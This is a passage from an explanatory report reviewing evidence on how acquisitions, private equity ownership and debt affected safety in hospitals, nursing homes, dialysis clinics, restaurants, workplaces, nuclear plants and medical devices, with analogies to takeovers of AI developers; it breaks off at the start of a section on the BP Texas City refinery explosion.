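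Surgical-site infections doubled at the acquired hospitals, from 10.8 to 21.6 per 10,000 stays involving the relevant operations, while they fell from 17.5 to 12.6 at the comparison hospitals. After adjustment for differences between patients, the increase relative to the comparison hospitals was 16.0 per 10,000. This is the study's least certain estimate, because these operations are a small share of all stays. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.3 to a rise of 34.2, so chance could explain the increase. The acquired hospitals also started with fewer of these infections than the comparison hospitals, and some of the rise might have happened under any owner.

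### Why fewer patients died in hospital

The share of patients who died in hospital, however, fell from 3.5 to 3.2 per cent at the acquired hospitals and from 3.5 to 3.3 per cent at the others. After adjustment, the fall was 0.2 percentage points larger at the acquired hospitals, which is hard to reconcile with care there having become more dangerous.

Part of the answer is that a hospital's death count excludes patients who die after being transferred to another hospital. Transfers to other acute hospitals rose by 12.2 per cent relative to the comparison group, and by 36.2 per cent among patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Stays also became 3.4 per cent shorter. Thirty-day mortality includes deaths wherever they occur, and Kannan and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups on that measure. They add that 30-day mortality had been lower at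 the acquired hospitals before the purchases, so a gap that closes afterwards may indicate a relative worsening.

Transfers probably don't explain the whole drop in deaths, though. The extra transfers came to about 0.3 per cent of stays, so about two in three of those patients would have had to die to account for it. The acquired hospitals also seem to have admitted slightly healthier people. Their patients' average age dropped by about a tenth of a year, and the share who were also on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, fell by 1.2 per cent. Healthier patients should also have fewer falls and infections, so the rise in injuries is harder to dismiss.

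A change in patient mix can itself be a harm if the hospital is turning people away. Jiao (2025), in *The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health for Medicaid*, compared 66 hospitals bought by private equity with 290 others and found that the acquired hospitals' share of Medicaid births fell by 12 per cent.

Another objection is that the new owners changed how hospitals keep records. Hospitals record diagnoses in codes that affect what Medicare pays them, so a fund that wants more revenue may push staff to record more illness. Something like this may have happened with sepsis patients, whose average age fell by half a year while their recorded burden of other diseases rose by 2.8 per cent. This explanation is less convincing for the injuries. Medicare pays nothing extra for hospital-acquired conditions and cuts payments to hospitals that have many, so an owner who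 wants more revenue has a reason to record fewer of them. Staff who were pushed to keep fuller records in general might still have recorded some that they used to miss.

Before the purchases, injury rates had followed similar trends in both groups, and funds did not mainly buy hospitals that were already failing. In *Deaths Rose in Emergency Rooms After Hospitals Were Acquired by Private Equity*, a Harvard Medical School release, Song told Miller that private equity has on average chosen financially stable hospitals, which can carry the new debt. Kannan and colleagues still caution that funds may have picked their hospitals for unmeasured reasons, and that their results do not prove causation.

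### Staffing

The same research group looked for a mechanism in a 2025 study of emergency departments and intensive care. They compared 49 hospitals bought by private equity with 293 matched hospitals, using data on more than a million emergency visits at the acquired hospitals and over six million at the others. Miller reports that after the purchases, the acquired hospitals cut salary spending by 18 per cent in emergency departments and 16 per cent in intensive care, relative to the comparison hospitals. The number of full-time employees hospital-wide fell by 11.6 per cent. Emergency departments had seven more deaths per 10,000 visits, a 13 per cent increase from a baseline of 52.

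The researchers think the staffing cuts are the likely reason for the extra deaths. The timing fits, and emergency departments depend on bedside staff. But the owners made other changes at the same time, and the results from intensive care fit this explanation less well. Salary cuts there were almost as deep, but deaths did not differ significantly, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Staffing cuts, ED mortality increases follow private equity hospital acquisition, study finds*. Transfers to other hospitals rose in both settings, particularly among sicker patients, which may have kept deaths in intensive care down.

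*Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals* (McHugh, Lasater and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on staffing itself. It compares 143 for-profit with 798 non-profit hospitals in ten states, using more than 1.17 million Medicare admissions and a survey of 17,368 bedside nurses. The death rate within 30 days of admission was higher at the for-profit hospitals, by 1.13 percentage points among medical patients and 0.48 points among surgical patients. Differences in how safe nurses considered their workload statistically accounted for 40 per cent of the gap among medical patients and 45 per cent among surgical patients.

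The for-profit hospitals were not short of money, with an average operating margin of 6.9 per cent compared with minus 1.8 per cent at the non-profits. Yet 71 per cent of nurses at the for-profit hospitals said staffing was unsafe, compared with 54 per cent at the non-profits. The survey also came close to measuring safety culture by asking about nurses' confidence that management would resolve safety problems. About 81 per cent at for-profit hospitals were not confident, compared with 65 per cent elsewhere.

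These hospitals had not necessarily changed owners, so the gaps may have existed for decades. Nurses who dislike their employer may also rate the staffing and management more harshly. Even if the estimates are right, more than half of the difference in deaths has some other cause. Counting safety staff after an AI deal would be a sensible first check, but a developer could keep every researcher and still take away their access to models or their power to delay a launch.

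### The heart-attack result

The strongest evidence in favour of private equity hospitals is *Association Between Hospital Private Equity Acquisition and Outcomes of Acute Medical Conditions* (Cerullo, Yang and colleagues, 2022). The researchers examined 21.1 million Medicare admissions through emergency departments for heart attack, stroke, heart failure, chronic lung disease or pneumonia. Private equity had bought 257 of the 3,559 hospitals in the study. At those hospitals, deaths within 30 days of a heart attack fell by 1.41 percentage points more than at the others. The researchers found no difference in deaths for the other four conditions, and no sign that the new owners had exaggerated how ill the patients were.

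This is compatible with the rise in injuries. A hospital can get better at treating heart attacks while more of its patients fall, and Cerullo and colleagues did not count falls or infections. The two studies also cover different hospitals. More than half of the acquired hospitals in the heart-attack study belonged to HCA, a very large chain that private equity firms bought in 2006. Kannan and colleagues excluded that deal because it predated their Medicare data. In the remaining hospitals, the estimated drop in heart-attack deaths was 1.10 points, with an interval from a drop of 2.74 to a rise of 0.54.

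Cerullo and colleagues suggest that heart attacks are an ideal target for a new owner trying to improve care, because doctors have clear guidelines and know that following them saves lives. Hart and colleagues' theory of contracts would predict something similar, since an owner has less room to cut quality that others can specify and check. An AI developer's new owner might likewise protect the tests whose results customers and regulators compare, and cut back on open-ended searches for unexpected dangers.

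### Nursing homes: deaths, debt and rent

Nursing homes give more cause for concern. Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, found that going to a home owned by private equity raised the risk of death by 11 per cent. Their data covered 4.2 million short-stay Medicare patients and about 12,400 homes between 2000 and 2017, including 1,674 that private equity bought. Because all of the homes were for-profit, a shift from charitable to commercial motives cannot explain the result. The theory that safety erodes mainly when a non-profit sells to a profit-seeking buyer is therefore too narrow.

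The ordinary difference-in-differences estimate is much smaller. The death rate during the stay or the 90 days after it rose by 0.3 percentage points, about 2 per cent of the average. But the acquired homes also began admitting healthier patients, with less dementia and less need for help in daily life, which could hide worse care. To account for this, Gupta and colleagues used the distance from each patient's home to the nearest acquired and non-acquired nursing homes.

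Most people choose a nursing home close to where they live. Among patients who lived relatively near a private equity home, 24 per cent went to one, compared with 4 per cent of those who lived relatively far from one. The two groups were very similar in age, sex and health. Suppose, as an invented example, that the death rate was 0.4 percentage points higher in the nearer group. If location affected deaths only through the choice of home, the extra 20 per cent of patients who went to private equity homes must account for that difference. Going to such a home would then raise the risk of death by 0.4 divided by 0.20, or 2 percentage points. The full calculation, which allows for the dates of purchases and for differences between homes, also gives an effect of about 2 points.

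This method still assumes that people who live near private equity homes are not more likely to die for some other reason, such as worse local hospitals. The researchers checked whether private equity's arrival in an area had changed heart attack deaths in local hospitals and found no effect. The estimate applies most directly to patients who take the nearest home, who may be less able to shop around. With further assumptions, Gupta and colleagues estimate a similar effect for the average patient, but little or no harm to those least inclined to choose a private equity home.

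After a purchase, nursing assistants and practical nurses, who help patients to move, wash and use the toilet, spent about 2.8 per cent fewer hours per patient. Hours worked by registered nurses, who have more training and handle medical care, rose by about 10 per cent from a much lower level. Deaths rose by 14 per cent among patients at lower medical risk and by 8 per cent among sicker ones, which would make sense if lower-risk patients depended more on the assistants.

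Staffing cuts again explain only part of the harm. Gupta and colleagues calculate from earlier research that the lost staff hours would raise the death rate by about 0.25 percentage points. That is nearly all of the simple estimate of 0.3 points but only about an eighth of the 2 points from the distance method. Either other changes in care caused most of the increase, or the distance method overstates it.

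The homes' finances changed far more than their staffing did, with more of the money that could have paid for care going to lenders, landlords and the fund. Interest payments rose by about 224 per cent, because in this kind of purchase the home usually has to repay the money borrowed to buy it. Rent payments for buildings rose by about 77 per cent. A fund can sell a home's building, pay the proceeds to its investors and leave the home to rent it back. Management fees rose by 5.7 per cent, while the homes' reported net income did not change.

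Homes with larger liabilities before the purchase had larger falls in staffing and quality ratings afterwards. This suggests but does not prove that debt contributed, because indebted homes may have differed in other ways. The evidence on property sales is even weaker. Gupta and colleagues show that rents rose but did not test whether care worsened more at the homes that paid more rent.

Other researchers have found less harm in nursing homes. Gupta and colleagues cite a study of five chains in Ohio that used a similar distance method and found little evidence of lower quality among long-term residents, though it did not examine deaths. They also cite two studies in which private equity homes did as well as or better than others during the COVID-19 pandemic.

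### Dialysis chains and imported procedures

Most buyers of AI developers are large operating companies, not private equity funds. The history of dialysis clinics, which filter the blood of people whose kidneys have failed, gives some reason to doubt that a buyer will take better care of a business it intends to keep. *How Acquisitions Affect Firm Behavior and Performance* (Eliason, Heebsh and colleagues, 2020) studies more than 1,200 purchases of independent clinics by large chains over twelve years, using records for nearly a million patients.

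The chains applied their own methods at the clinics they acquired. Doses of Epogen, an anaemia drug for which Medicare then paid a fixed amount per unit, rose by 129 per cent. The new owners replaced nurses with less-skilled technicians, and each employee looked after 11.7 per cent more patients. Eliason and colleagues found that patients became 4.2 per cent more likely to go into hospital in a given month. Survival among new patients fell by 1.3 to 2.9 per cent, depending on the period measured. New patients were 8.5 per cent less likely to receive a kidney transplant or join the waiting list in their first year.

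Some measures of care improved. Patients became 1.8 per cent more likely to have enough waste removed from their blood, and 12.2 per cent less likely to have too little haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen. But they were 10.0 per cent more likely to have too much haemoglobin, as expected from the higher doses, and fewer were within the recommended range. Medicare also paid 6.9 per cent more per treatment.

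Dialysis patients go to the same clinic several times a week, often for years, so the researchers could compare many of the same patients before and after a takeover. This largely rules out the explanation that the chains had attracted sicker people. The harm was about the same where the purchase had not made the local market more concentrated, so lost competition does not explain it either. Patients rarely switch clinics, and a clinic has little to gain from being better than its neighbour.

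The independent clinics could have raised their Epogen doses without selling, but they seem to have held back mainly because they paid more for the drug. Large chains bought it at a discount, and an independent clinic that copied their doses would have made only 55 per cent of the chains' profits. The buyer's existing business made a harmful practice more profitable for the buyer than for the seller. Something similar could happen when a company with a huge customer base buys an AI developer, because it may earn more from each early release than the developer could alone.

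### Ordinary hospital mergers

When hospitals buy other hospitals, patients seem to come to less harm. *Changes in Quality of Care after Hospital Mergers and Acquisitions* (Beaulieu, Dafny and colleagues, 2020) compared 246 hospitals that changed hands between 2009 and 2013 with 1,986 that did not. The comparison group excluded nearby competitors of the acquired hospitals, in case the mergers had affected them too.

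By the third year after the purchase, there was no significant change in readmissions or in deaths within 30 days. The estimated change in deaths was a fall of 0.03 percentage points, with an interval from a fall of 0.20 to a rise of 0.14. Patients' ratings of their experience got modestly worse, equivalent to a fall from the 50th to the 41st percentile of hospitals, and the decline grew over time. The acquired hospitals also got better at following recommended procedures, but nearly all of that improvement came before the purchase, so a researcher who simply compared the hospitals before and after would have wrongly credited the new owners.

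The results from Beaulieu and colleagues give little support to fears that deaths generally rise after hospital mergers. But the researchers did not count falls or infections, the harms that worried Kannan and colleagues, and these can rise without any visible change in deaths. The results therefore do not rule out an increase in these harms after ordinary mergers.

### When harm appeared and when it did not

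The fall in patients' ratings after ordinary mergers came largely from purchases by hospitals that already had poor ratings. Together with the dialysis results, this suggests that a buyer's existing practices are a better guide to what will happen than its promises about the target. Anyone assessing an AI acquisition could start by looking at how the buyer tests its own models.

Purchases helped more often when the target lacked resources that the buyer had. Jiang, Fingar and colleagues (2021), in *Quality of Care Before and After Mergers and Acquisitions of Rural Hospitals*, compared 172 merged rural hospitals with 266 that stayed independent. Deaths from heart attacks, heart failure, stroke and pneumonia fell more at the merged hospitals. *Quality and Safety Outcomes of a Hospital Merger Following a Full Integration* describes an academic hospital system that took over a poorly resourced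 community hospital and fully integrated it. The study reports a 27 per cent fall in the death rate, but it covers a single hospital and lacks a large comparison group. Deaths were well above average at the first measurement after the merger and fell only later, much as Weber and Camerer's merged teams slowed down before they recovered.

The effects of private equity ownership varied. In primary care, Dixit and colleagues found slightly fewer emergency visits after purchases. In hospitals, the effect may depend on what a previous owner has already cut. *Financial Health After Private Equity Hospitals Are Sold* (Kannan and Song, 2025) found that first-time private equity owners, excluding HCA, reduced spending by $586 per available bed per day. But when those owners sold to a second private equity firm, spending rose by $316 more than at hospitals sold to other for-profit companies. That comparison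 covers only 36 hospitals, and the extra money may have gone to rent or administration instead of nurses.

Harm was also more common where owners did not lose business by providing poor care. Nursing homes' official quality ratings fell after private equity purchases, yet admissions rose by 3.3 per cent. The fall in ratings came entirely from homes that relied more than average on revenue from Medicare, where the government pays instead of the patient. Competition may help where patients respond to quality. Gupta and colleagues cite research in which private equity owners made more nurses available in competitive markets and fewer in concentrated ones.

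Regulation probably affected which staff the nursing homes cut. Medicare checks that a home has enough registered nurses before paying for care there, and registered nurses' hours rose after the purchases. Regulators watched the staffing of nursing assistants less closely, and the assistants' hours fell.

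## Recalls, restaurant inspections, injuries and nuclear plants

Regulators influenced which staff nursing homes cut, and they also inspect restaurants, workplaces and nuclear plants. In these industries, researchers have mostly found that safety held steady or improved under new owners. But they have found more product recalls at medical device companies that buy other companies, and at companies with heavy debts. The two sets of results are hard to compare because recalls and inspections measure different things.

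### What a count of failures measures

A recall requires a faulty product and somebody who finds the fault and acts on it. Suppose a maker of heart monitors sells 10 faulty models a year and recalls the 5 it catches. A new owner improves the design work, which reduces the faulty models to 8, and the checks, which catch 7 of those. Recalls have risen by 40 per cent although the products are safer. A worse owner could let the faulty models rise to 12, close the complaints department and recall only 3.

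A high number of incident reports can also mean either that a plant is dangerous or that its operator reports honestly. French nuclear operators must report significant events to ASN, the country's nuclear safety regulator. ASN warned in its 2020 report that the number of events depends on how fully operators comply with this requirement, so it does not treat a trend in the count as a trend in safety. Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque (2022) faced the same problem in *The effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety and compliance*, a study of French plants. They analysed particular subsets of events separately to put a lower bound on the effect of monitoring on safety.

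If an AI developer publishes twice as many incident reports after a deal, its models may have become more dangerous, or its staff may have become more willing to report problems. Incident counts are a more reliable measure of safety when an outsider records the failures or when the failures are too obvious to hide.

### Restaurants bought by private equity

Florida inspects every restaurant in the state, usually twice a year, and doesn't announce routine visits. Bernstein and Sheen (2014), in *The Operational Consequences of Private Equity Buyouts*, used the results to follow 94 restaurant chains that private equity funds bought between 2002 and 2012, including Burger King. These chains had about 3,700 of the state's more than 50,000 restaurants. The inspectors checked 58 practices and classed a violation as critical if it was likely to contribute directly to contamination or illness, as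 when a kitchen stores cooked food at the wrong temperature. Bernstein and Sheen left out follow-up visits because restaurants know those dates in advance and can clean up.

After a purchase, critical violations fell by 0.66 per inspection, or about 15 per cent, relative to other restaurants. They still fell when the researchers compared each restaurant only with others in the same zip code. The number had been flat for three years before the purchase and then declined steadily for four. Non-critical violations, such as poor lighting, did not change. In a summary of the final paper, Bernstein (2016) reports that violations had fallen by 25 per cent by the fourth year. The 15 per cent figure averages the whole period after the purchase, including early years when little had changed.

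The funds might have picked chains that were going to improve anyway. To test this, Bernstein and Sheen compared two kinds of restaurant found in many chains: those the company owns and those run by independent franchisees who license the name. Both have the same menu and sign, and customers can't easily tell them apart. But a chain's new owner has little power to make franchisees do anything the franchise contract doesn't mention, such as retraining the cooks. If the chains had been going to improve anyway, both kinds of restaurant should have improved equally.

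In chains with both franchised and company-owned restaurants, critical violations per inspection fell by 0.22 at the franchised ones after the chain changed owners, which could be chance, and by 0.32 more than that at the company-owned ones. Comparing restaurants within the same chain deals with selection better than most studies of ownership do. Franchisees close to a company-owned restaurant also caught up over time, perhaps because they had to compete with it. If so, the comparison understates the new owners' effect.

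Restaurants made this improvement while slightly reducing their staff and lowering their menu prices relative to competitors. Most of the gains came in food handling, training and advice to consumers, which depend more on how managers run a kitchen than on how much they spend. Bernstein reports that violations fell more when the fund partners in charge had previously run businesses, particularly restaurants, than when they came from finance or banking.

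An owner could train staff to follow the 58 practices on the checklist and neglect everything else. This matters less if those practices are the ones that prevent illness, and there is some evidence that they are. Bernstein and Sheen cite earlier research which found that after restaurants had to display hygiene grades, violations fell and fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning. Higher scores on a standard set of AI safety tests would likewise be reassuring only if the tests predicted harm.

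Good hygiene also appears to be profitable. A restaurant with about four more critical violations than usual in one year was almost 15 per cent more likely to close in the next. Inspectors rarely force a restaurant to shut, so owners chose nearly all of these closures, presumably because the restaurants were losing money. The bad inspections may not have caused the losses, since a badly run restaurant is likely to have both a dirty kitchen and few customers. Either way, a fund that wants to sell a chain at a profit has reason to fix whatever is causing the violations.

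### Injuries at work

*Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) studies companies that private equity firms took off the stock market between 1997 and 2007. It uses injury logs from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual survey, in which employers must record every injury that needs more than first aid. The study matches each acquired workplace with up to five others of similar size in the same industry, and compares the four years before the buyout with the four years after.

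The acquired workplaces had averaged 6.7 injuries per 100 employees a year. After the buyouts, that rate fell by 0.74 to 1.00 relative to the comparison workplaces, or by 11.1 to 15.0 per cent, depending on the calculation. At a workplace of average size, with 448 employees, that is three or four fewer injuries a year. Injuries that kept people off work or restricted what they could do fell by 7.0 to 12.9 per cent. The improvement appeared only in the second year, which makes sense if new working methods take time to have an effect, and it lasted at least until the fourth.

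Employers fill in these logs themselves, so supervisors could have produced the same numbers by discouraging workers from reporting injuries. Cohn and colleagues therefore also examined unannounced inspections by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety agency. After the buyouts, inspectors were 8.8 to 11.6 per cent less likely to find a violation at the acquired workplaces than at comparison workplaces, and 22.1 to 29.3 per cent less likely to find a serious one. If the new owners had only suppressed reports, inspectors should have found as many violations as before.

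This check has weaknesses. Many of the inspections followed accidents or complaints, so the inspected workplaces were not typical. Because inspectors seldom returned to the same workplace, the researchers also could not compare each one with its own past. Still, it is unlikely that supervisors happened to begin hiding injuries just as inspectors began finding fewer hazards.

The drop in the injury rate does not appear to come from the owners cutting dangerous jobs. The job cuts fell mainly on workplaces that already had few injuries, and the improvement was no larger in industries with a lot of routine work, which is the easiest kind to automate or move abroad.

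It is less clear how the owners reduced injuries. Executives told the researchers that their companies had concentrated on their main operations and collected more information at every level, in some cases about safety, but executives are not neutral judges of their own management. The more obvious changes in governance do not explain the fall in injury rates. Rates fell no further where the fund had replaced the chair or added directors, and they fell less where it had replaced the chief executive.

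Debt seems to have limited the improvement. Injury rates fell less after buyouts that left more debt, though the researchers knew the debt levels for only some of the companies. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016), a separate study, found that injury rates rise with debt and with unexpected cash shortages, and fall when extra cash comes in. Buyouts usually add a lot of debt, so the other changes must have more than offset its effect on injuries.

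The improvement may have come from no longer facing pressure from the stock market. It was larger at companies that many analysts had followed and whose big investors traded often, and there was no discernible change after buyouts of companies that were already private. Managers under pressure to meet quarterly profit forecasts may put off spending on safety because the benefits arrive later. Cohn and colleagues call this explanation speculative, since heavily traded companies differ from others in many ways. If it is right, it would be a reason for concern about AI developers, because Anthropic and SpaceX both went public in 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's power to elect most of Anthropic's board may protect that company from some of this pressure.

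### Nuclear plants after deregulation

The most feared accident at a nuclear plant, as perhaps at an AI developer, is rare and could do more damage than the owner could pay for. Utilities used to own all American reactors and charge prices that covered their costs. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold almost half of the 103 reactors to independent power companies. Davis and Wolfram (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that these changes were associated with a 10 per cent increase in operating efficiency, mainly because reactors shut down less often and for less time. Owners could also reduce shutdowns by skipping maintenance, as some policymakers had feared they would.

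Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the reactors that utilities sold with those they kept, and found that safety improved at those sold. The sold plants had fewer fires and fewer unplanned power changes of the kind that indicate a malfunction. Their workers received less radiation, and the regulator took fewer serious enforcement actions against them. These measures depend less on the operator's honesty than a count of reported events would. An operator could omit a small fault from its reports, but it can hardly conceal that a reactor has stopped, and it does not control the regulator's enforcement.

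Hausman attributes the improvement to the cost of a shutdown. A 2,000-megawatt plant that sells electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour loses $120,000 in sales every hour it is shut down. If a fire closes it for ten days, it loses $28.8 million in sales and must also pay for repairs. Nearly all of those sales would have been profit because nuclear fuel is cheap. Under the old pricing rules, a utility had less to lose because its customers paid for its costs. The new owners could make more money by preventing the faults that stop a reactor, which also made the plant safer.

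The evidence for an improvement is weaker than it first appeared. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) repeated the analysis of unplanned emergency shutdowns and corrected several problems in the method and data. They found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman replied to their criticisms the same year. A benefit that depends on two years of data is a poor basis for expecting new owners to improve safety elsewhere. But Lei and Tsai did not find that safety had got worse either, even though the reactors were running more. Because these shutdowns are rare, a modest decline in safety could have gone unnoticed.

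The sales also coincided with the end of price regulation, so the benefit may have come from the new prices rather than the new owners. It may also have come from the buyers' greater experience, since the three largest companies came to control more than a third of the country's nuclear capacity. However, Davis and Wolfram found that this consolidation explained very little of the gain in efficiency. The American results may not apply in other countries. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) extended their analysis to nuclear plants worldwide and found that restructuring's effect on reliability varied widely, with the clearest successes in the United States and Canada.

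Hausman warns against concluding that the market will keep reactors safe. Nobody can measure the risk of a disaster directly, so the research assumes that plants with fewer small incidents are also less likely to have one. Owners have limited liability for a disaster, which is the problem Shavell described. Hausman's explanation also requires a regulator that can close an unsafe plant, because otherwise the owner could keep selling electricity from it. An owner who expects to shut a plant soon has less future profit to protect and may leave repairs undone.

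By the same reasoning, the owner of an AI developer would invest more in preventing faults if a serious one would mean withdrawing a profitable model for weeks. The owner would not have that reason to prevent a danger that left the model working normally for paying customers.

### Product quality after mergers

Research on ordinary products covers deals closer to those in AI, because the buyers are mostly operating companies. *The Real Product Market Impact of Mergers* (Sheen, 2014) reports that when two competitors merge, their products become more alike in quality and their prices fall relative to other companies' prices. These changes take two to three years to appear fully and are stronger in mature industries. Sheen used data on product quality, so his results do not depend on whether companies admit their failures.

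*Do Mergers Hurt Product Quality?* (2013), an article about this research, reports that mergers generally have little effect on quality. Some customers can still end up with a worse product. If one company's products score 80 and the other's 60, and both move to 70 after the merger, the average is unchanged, but people who bought the better product now get a worse one. Similarly, when a company with weak testing buys a careful AI developer, its own models might become safer while the developer's become more dangerous. The overall effect would depend on how many people use each model and how much damage each could do.

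Atalay, Sorensen and colleagues (2023), in *Product Repositioning by Merging Firms*, found a similar movement towards the centre after 66 mergers in packaged consumer goods. The merged companies ended up with fewer products that were more alike. The researchers suggest that it is cheaper to make similar goods, or that managers are good only at particular kinds of product.

*Non-price Effects of Mergers and Acquisitions* (Haucap and Stiebale, 2023), a review for the European Commission, reports mixed results on product quality and variety but much clearer evidence of harm to innovation. Its assessment is somewhat more favourable for vertical mergers, in which a company combines with its supplier or customer, than for mergers between competitors. Many AI deals are partly vertical, because the buyer or investor supplies chips or computing power to the developer. But some of these suppliers also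 build competing models, so the more favourable assessment applies only in part.

### Medical devices and distance from the buyer's own technology

Kim found in *Transplant Rejection?* that American medical device companies that make more acquisitions have more recalls. Failures are more common when the purchases have less to do with the buyer's core technology. Kim links these failures to coordination problems and to asymmetric information, where the seller knows things about the product that the buyer does not. A company that has made surgical tools for decades may not know how a heart monitor's software can fail. The engineers who do know may leave after the purchase or find that their new managers don't understand their warnings.

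Another study of the same industry, *Fast or Furious Acquisition of Innovation on Product Recall*, found that new products from acquired companies were more likely to have defects, but that the risk of a recall was lower when buyer and target worked in the same area of technology. Kim, Shin and Lee argue in *Negative consequences of being acquired on new product quality* that an acquisition can disrupt coordination in the acquired company's own development work.

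A company that buys many others also has more products to recall. *Product Recalls in the Medical Device Industry*, which covers 2002 to 2005, found that device makers with broader product ranges and a focus on research had more recalls. This objection applies less to the finding about distance, because related and unrelated purchases both add products. However, companies may look far from their own field because their existing products are in trouble, in which case some of the recalls might have happened without the purchases.

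The buyers might also have been better than the sellers at finding faults. Kim has some evidence against this, since recalls of acquired products tended to be more serious. Better checking would probably add mostly minor recalls, because serious faults are more likely to be found whoever owns the company. This evidence is not conclusive, because a large company might find a dangerous fault by running tests that a start-up could not afford.

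On this evidence, a buyer that already has people who build and test similar models should be a better owner for an AI developer. A rocket company would seem a worse owner than a technology company with its own AI researchers, though SpaceX and xAI shared an owner before they merged and may have known each other's business well. A close match also has a disadvantage, since Haucap and Stiebale report that mergers damage innovation most when the two companies have similar technology.

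### Debt and recalls

Maksimovic and Titman's theory implies that heavily indebted companies will let product quality fall. *Product Recalls, Resource Reallocation, and Contagion along the Supply Chain* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2013) tested this with 816 recalls by publicly traded American companies between 2006 and 2010, covering cars, food, drugs, medical devices and consumer products. Companies with more debt, or at greater risk of bankruptcy, were more likely to have a recall. The paper cites similar results for supermarkets, where indebted chains ran out of stock more often, and for airlines in financial trouble.

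Kini and colleagues treat a recall as a sign of poor quality and do not separate faults from the willingness to admit them. This may make their finding more convincing, because a company that is short of money has a strong reason to put off an expensive recall. The records therefore probably miss more faults at indebted companies than at others. Causation could still run the other way if unreliable products drive away a company's customers and force it to borrow.

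In their data, recalls were linked to several other things that a deal can change. They were more common at companies with a larger market share, which fits the idea that a company facing little competition can let quality fall. They were less common at companies that had few suppliers or made their own parts, and at those whose institutional shareholders held large stakes for a long time. A deal between an AI developer and its cloud supplier could bring a long-term shareholder and closer coordination, which should help, but it could also reduce competition. Recalls were also more common at companies with a wider pay gap between the chief executive and the next layer of managers, which made promotion worth more.

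These are correlations, and some of them change direction from one study to another. For example, Kini and colleagues found fewer recalls at companies that spent more on research, but both studies that examined research spending or research focus at medical device makers linked it to more recalls. Research spending may improve products in some industries and lead to newer, less familiar ones in others.

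The studies also disagree about how much a recall costs the owner. Kini and colleagues found that a company's shares lost an average of 1.72 per cent, or about $286 million, over the 11 trading days around a recall announcement. Its main suppliers' shares lost 1.23 per cent. But *Product Recalls in the Medical Device Industry* found no significant loss for device makers overall. If investors barely react to a device recall, an owner has less financial reason to check an unfamiliar product carefully before selling it, which may partly explain Kim's results.

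### Minority investments and alliances

Large companies also buy stakes in start-ups without taking them over, which is called corporate venture capital. Bendig, Hensellek and Schulte (2023), in *Beneficial, Harmful, or Both?*, studied how these deals affect the safety of large American companies' products. They found that recalls first rise with the number of deals and then fall. They found the same pattern for alliances between companies.

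Social Science Space's *Stuck-in-the-Middle Venturing Strategies Can Hurt You and Your Customers* (2023), a summary of the study, gives these effects in dollars. In a fast-changing market, six venture deals could lead to recall costs of up to $43.5 million, or about 36 per cent of the deals' estimated value of $122 million. It reports that companies with six to eight alliances, by contrast, reduced their likelihood of a recall to zero in all market conditions. The zero probably reflects the curve that the researchers fitted to their data, since no manufacturer can be certain of never having a recall. The general pattern is more believable because they also found it in a second sample, from the consumer goods industry. A company with a few deals may have to divide its attention among unfamiliar partners, while one with many may have learned how to work with partners.

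This study looks at recalls by the investing companies. An equivalent study of AI would test whether Amazon's products became safer after it invested in Anthropic, but it is more important to know what happened to the safety of Anthropic's products.

### Inspection, cost and expertise

The industries with better results generally had outsiders who could find failures and owners who lost money from them:

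| | Who can find the failure | What it costs the owner | After the deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | State inspectors, without notice | Fines, lost customers | Fewer critical violations |
| Workplaces | Employers, with surprise inspections as a check | Fines, lawsuits, lost working time | Fewer injuries at companies that left the stock market |
| Nuclear plants | Operators and the regulator | Lost electricity sales | No visible decline, possibly some improvement |
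| Medical devices | Makers, users and the regulator | Little loss of share value | More recalls |

Four industries are too few to show which of these conditions matters, because they also differ in the kind of buyer and in how researchers measured safety. Comparisons within one industry are more informative. Restaurants improved more under partners who knew the business, and recalls were less common when a device maker bought a company in its own field. Both results suggest that expertise matters separately from oversight, because all the restaurants in the study faced the same inspectors and all the device makers faced the same regulator. Workplace injuries fell less when debt was heavier, which suggests that an owner's finances matter even when inspectors can arrive at any time.

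The timing of outside checks may also matter. A restaurant inspector can see the kitchen and make the owner fix problems before anyone falls ill. A recall usually comes after people have bought the product, and sometimes after it has hurt them. For an AI developer, the equivalent of a kitchen inspection would be an unannounced audit of how staff were testing an unreleased model. Public incident reports are more like recalls, and a new owner might resell the developer before the first report appears.

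All of these studies count failures common enough for statistical analysis, such as cut fingers and badly stored food. A company can reduce these failures while its risk of a disaster grows, if managers focus on what they can count every month. To study disasters, researchers have to rely on investigations of single accidents, which give far more detail about what managers knew but have no comparison group.

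## What accident inquiries say about mergers: BP Texas City and Boeing

After a disaster, investigators can demand emails, budgets and audits, and work out which decisions led to it. Two major inquiries examined companies that had merged. One followed the 2005 explosion at an oil refinery that BP had acquired when it merged with the American company Amoco. The other followed the crashes of two Boeing airliners in 2018 and 2019, two decades after Boeing bought its rival McDonnell Douglas.

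### The explosion at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at the Texas City refinery were restarting a unit after a month of maintenance. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes how they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for over three hours while none flowed out. A faulty gauge showed the level falling, and the high-level alarm failed. The liquid overflowed, shot out of a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which an idling truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 contractors in and around temporary trailers and injured 180 others.

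The stack, a 1950s design, had never had a flare, which burns off escaping gas and would have made the release much less dangerous. The operator at the controls had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. He was also working alone, although a staffing review had recommended a second operator for every restart.

### Cuts after the merger

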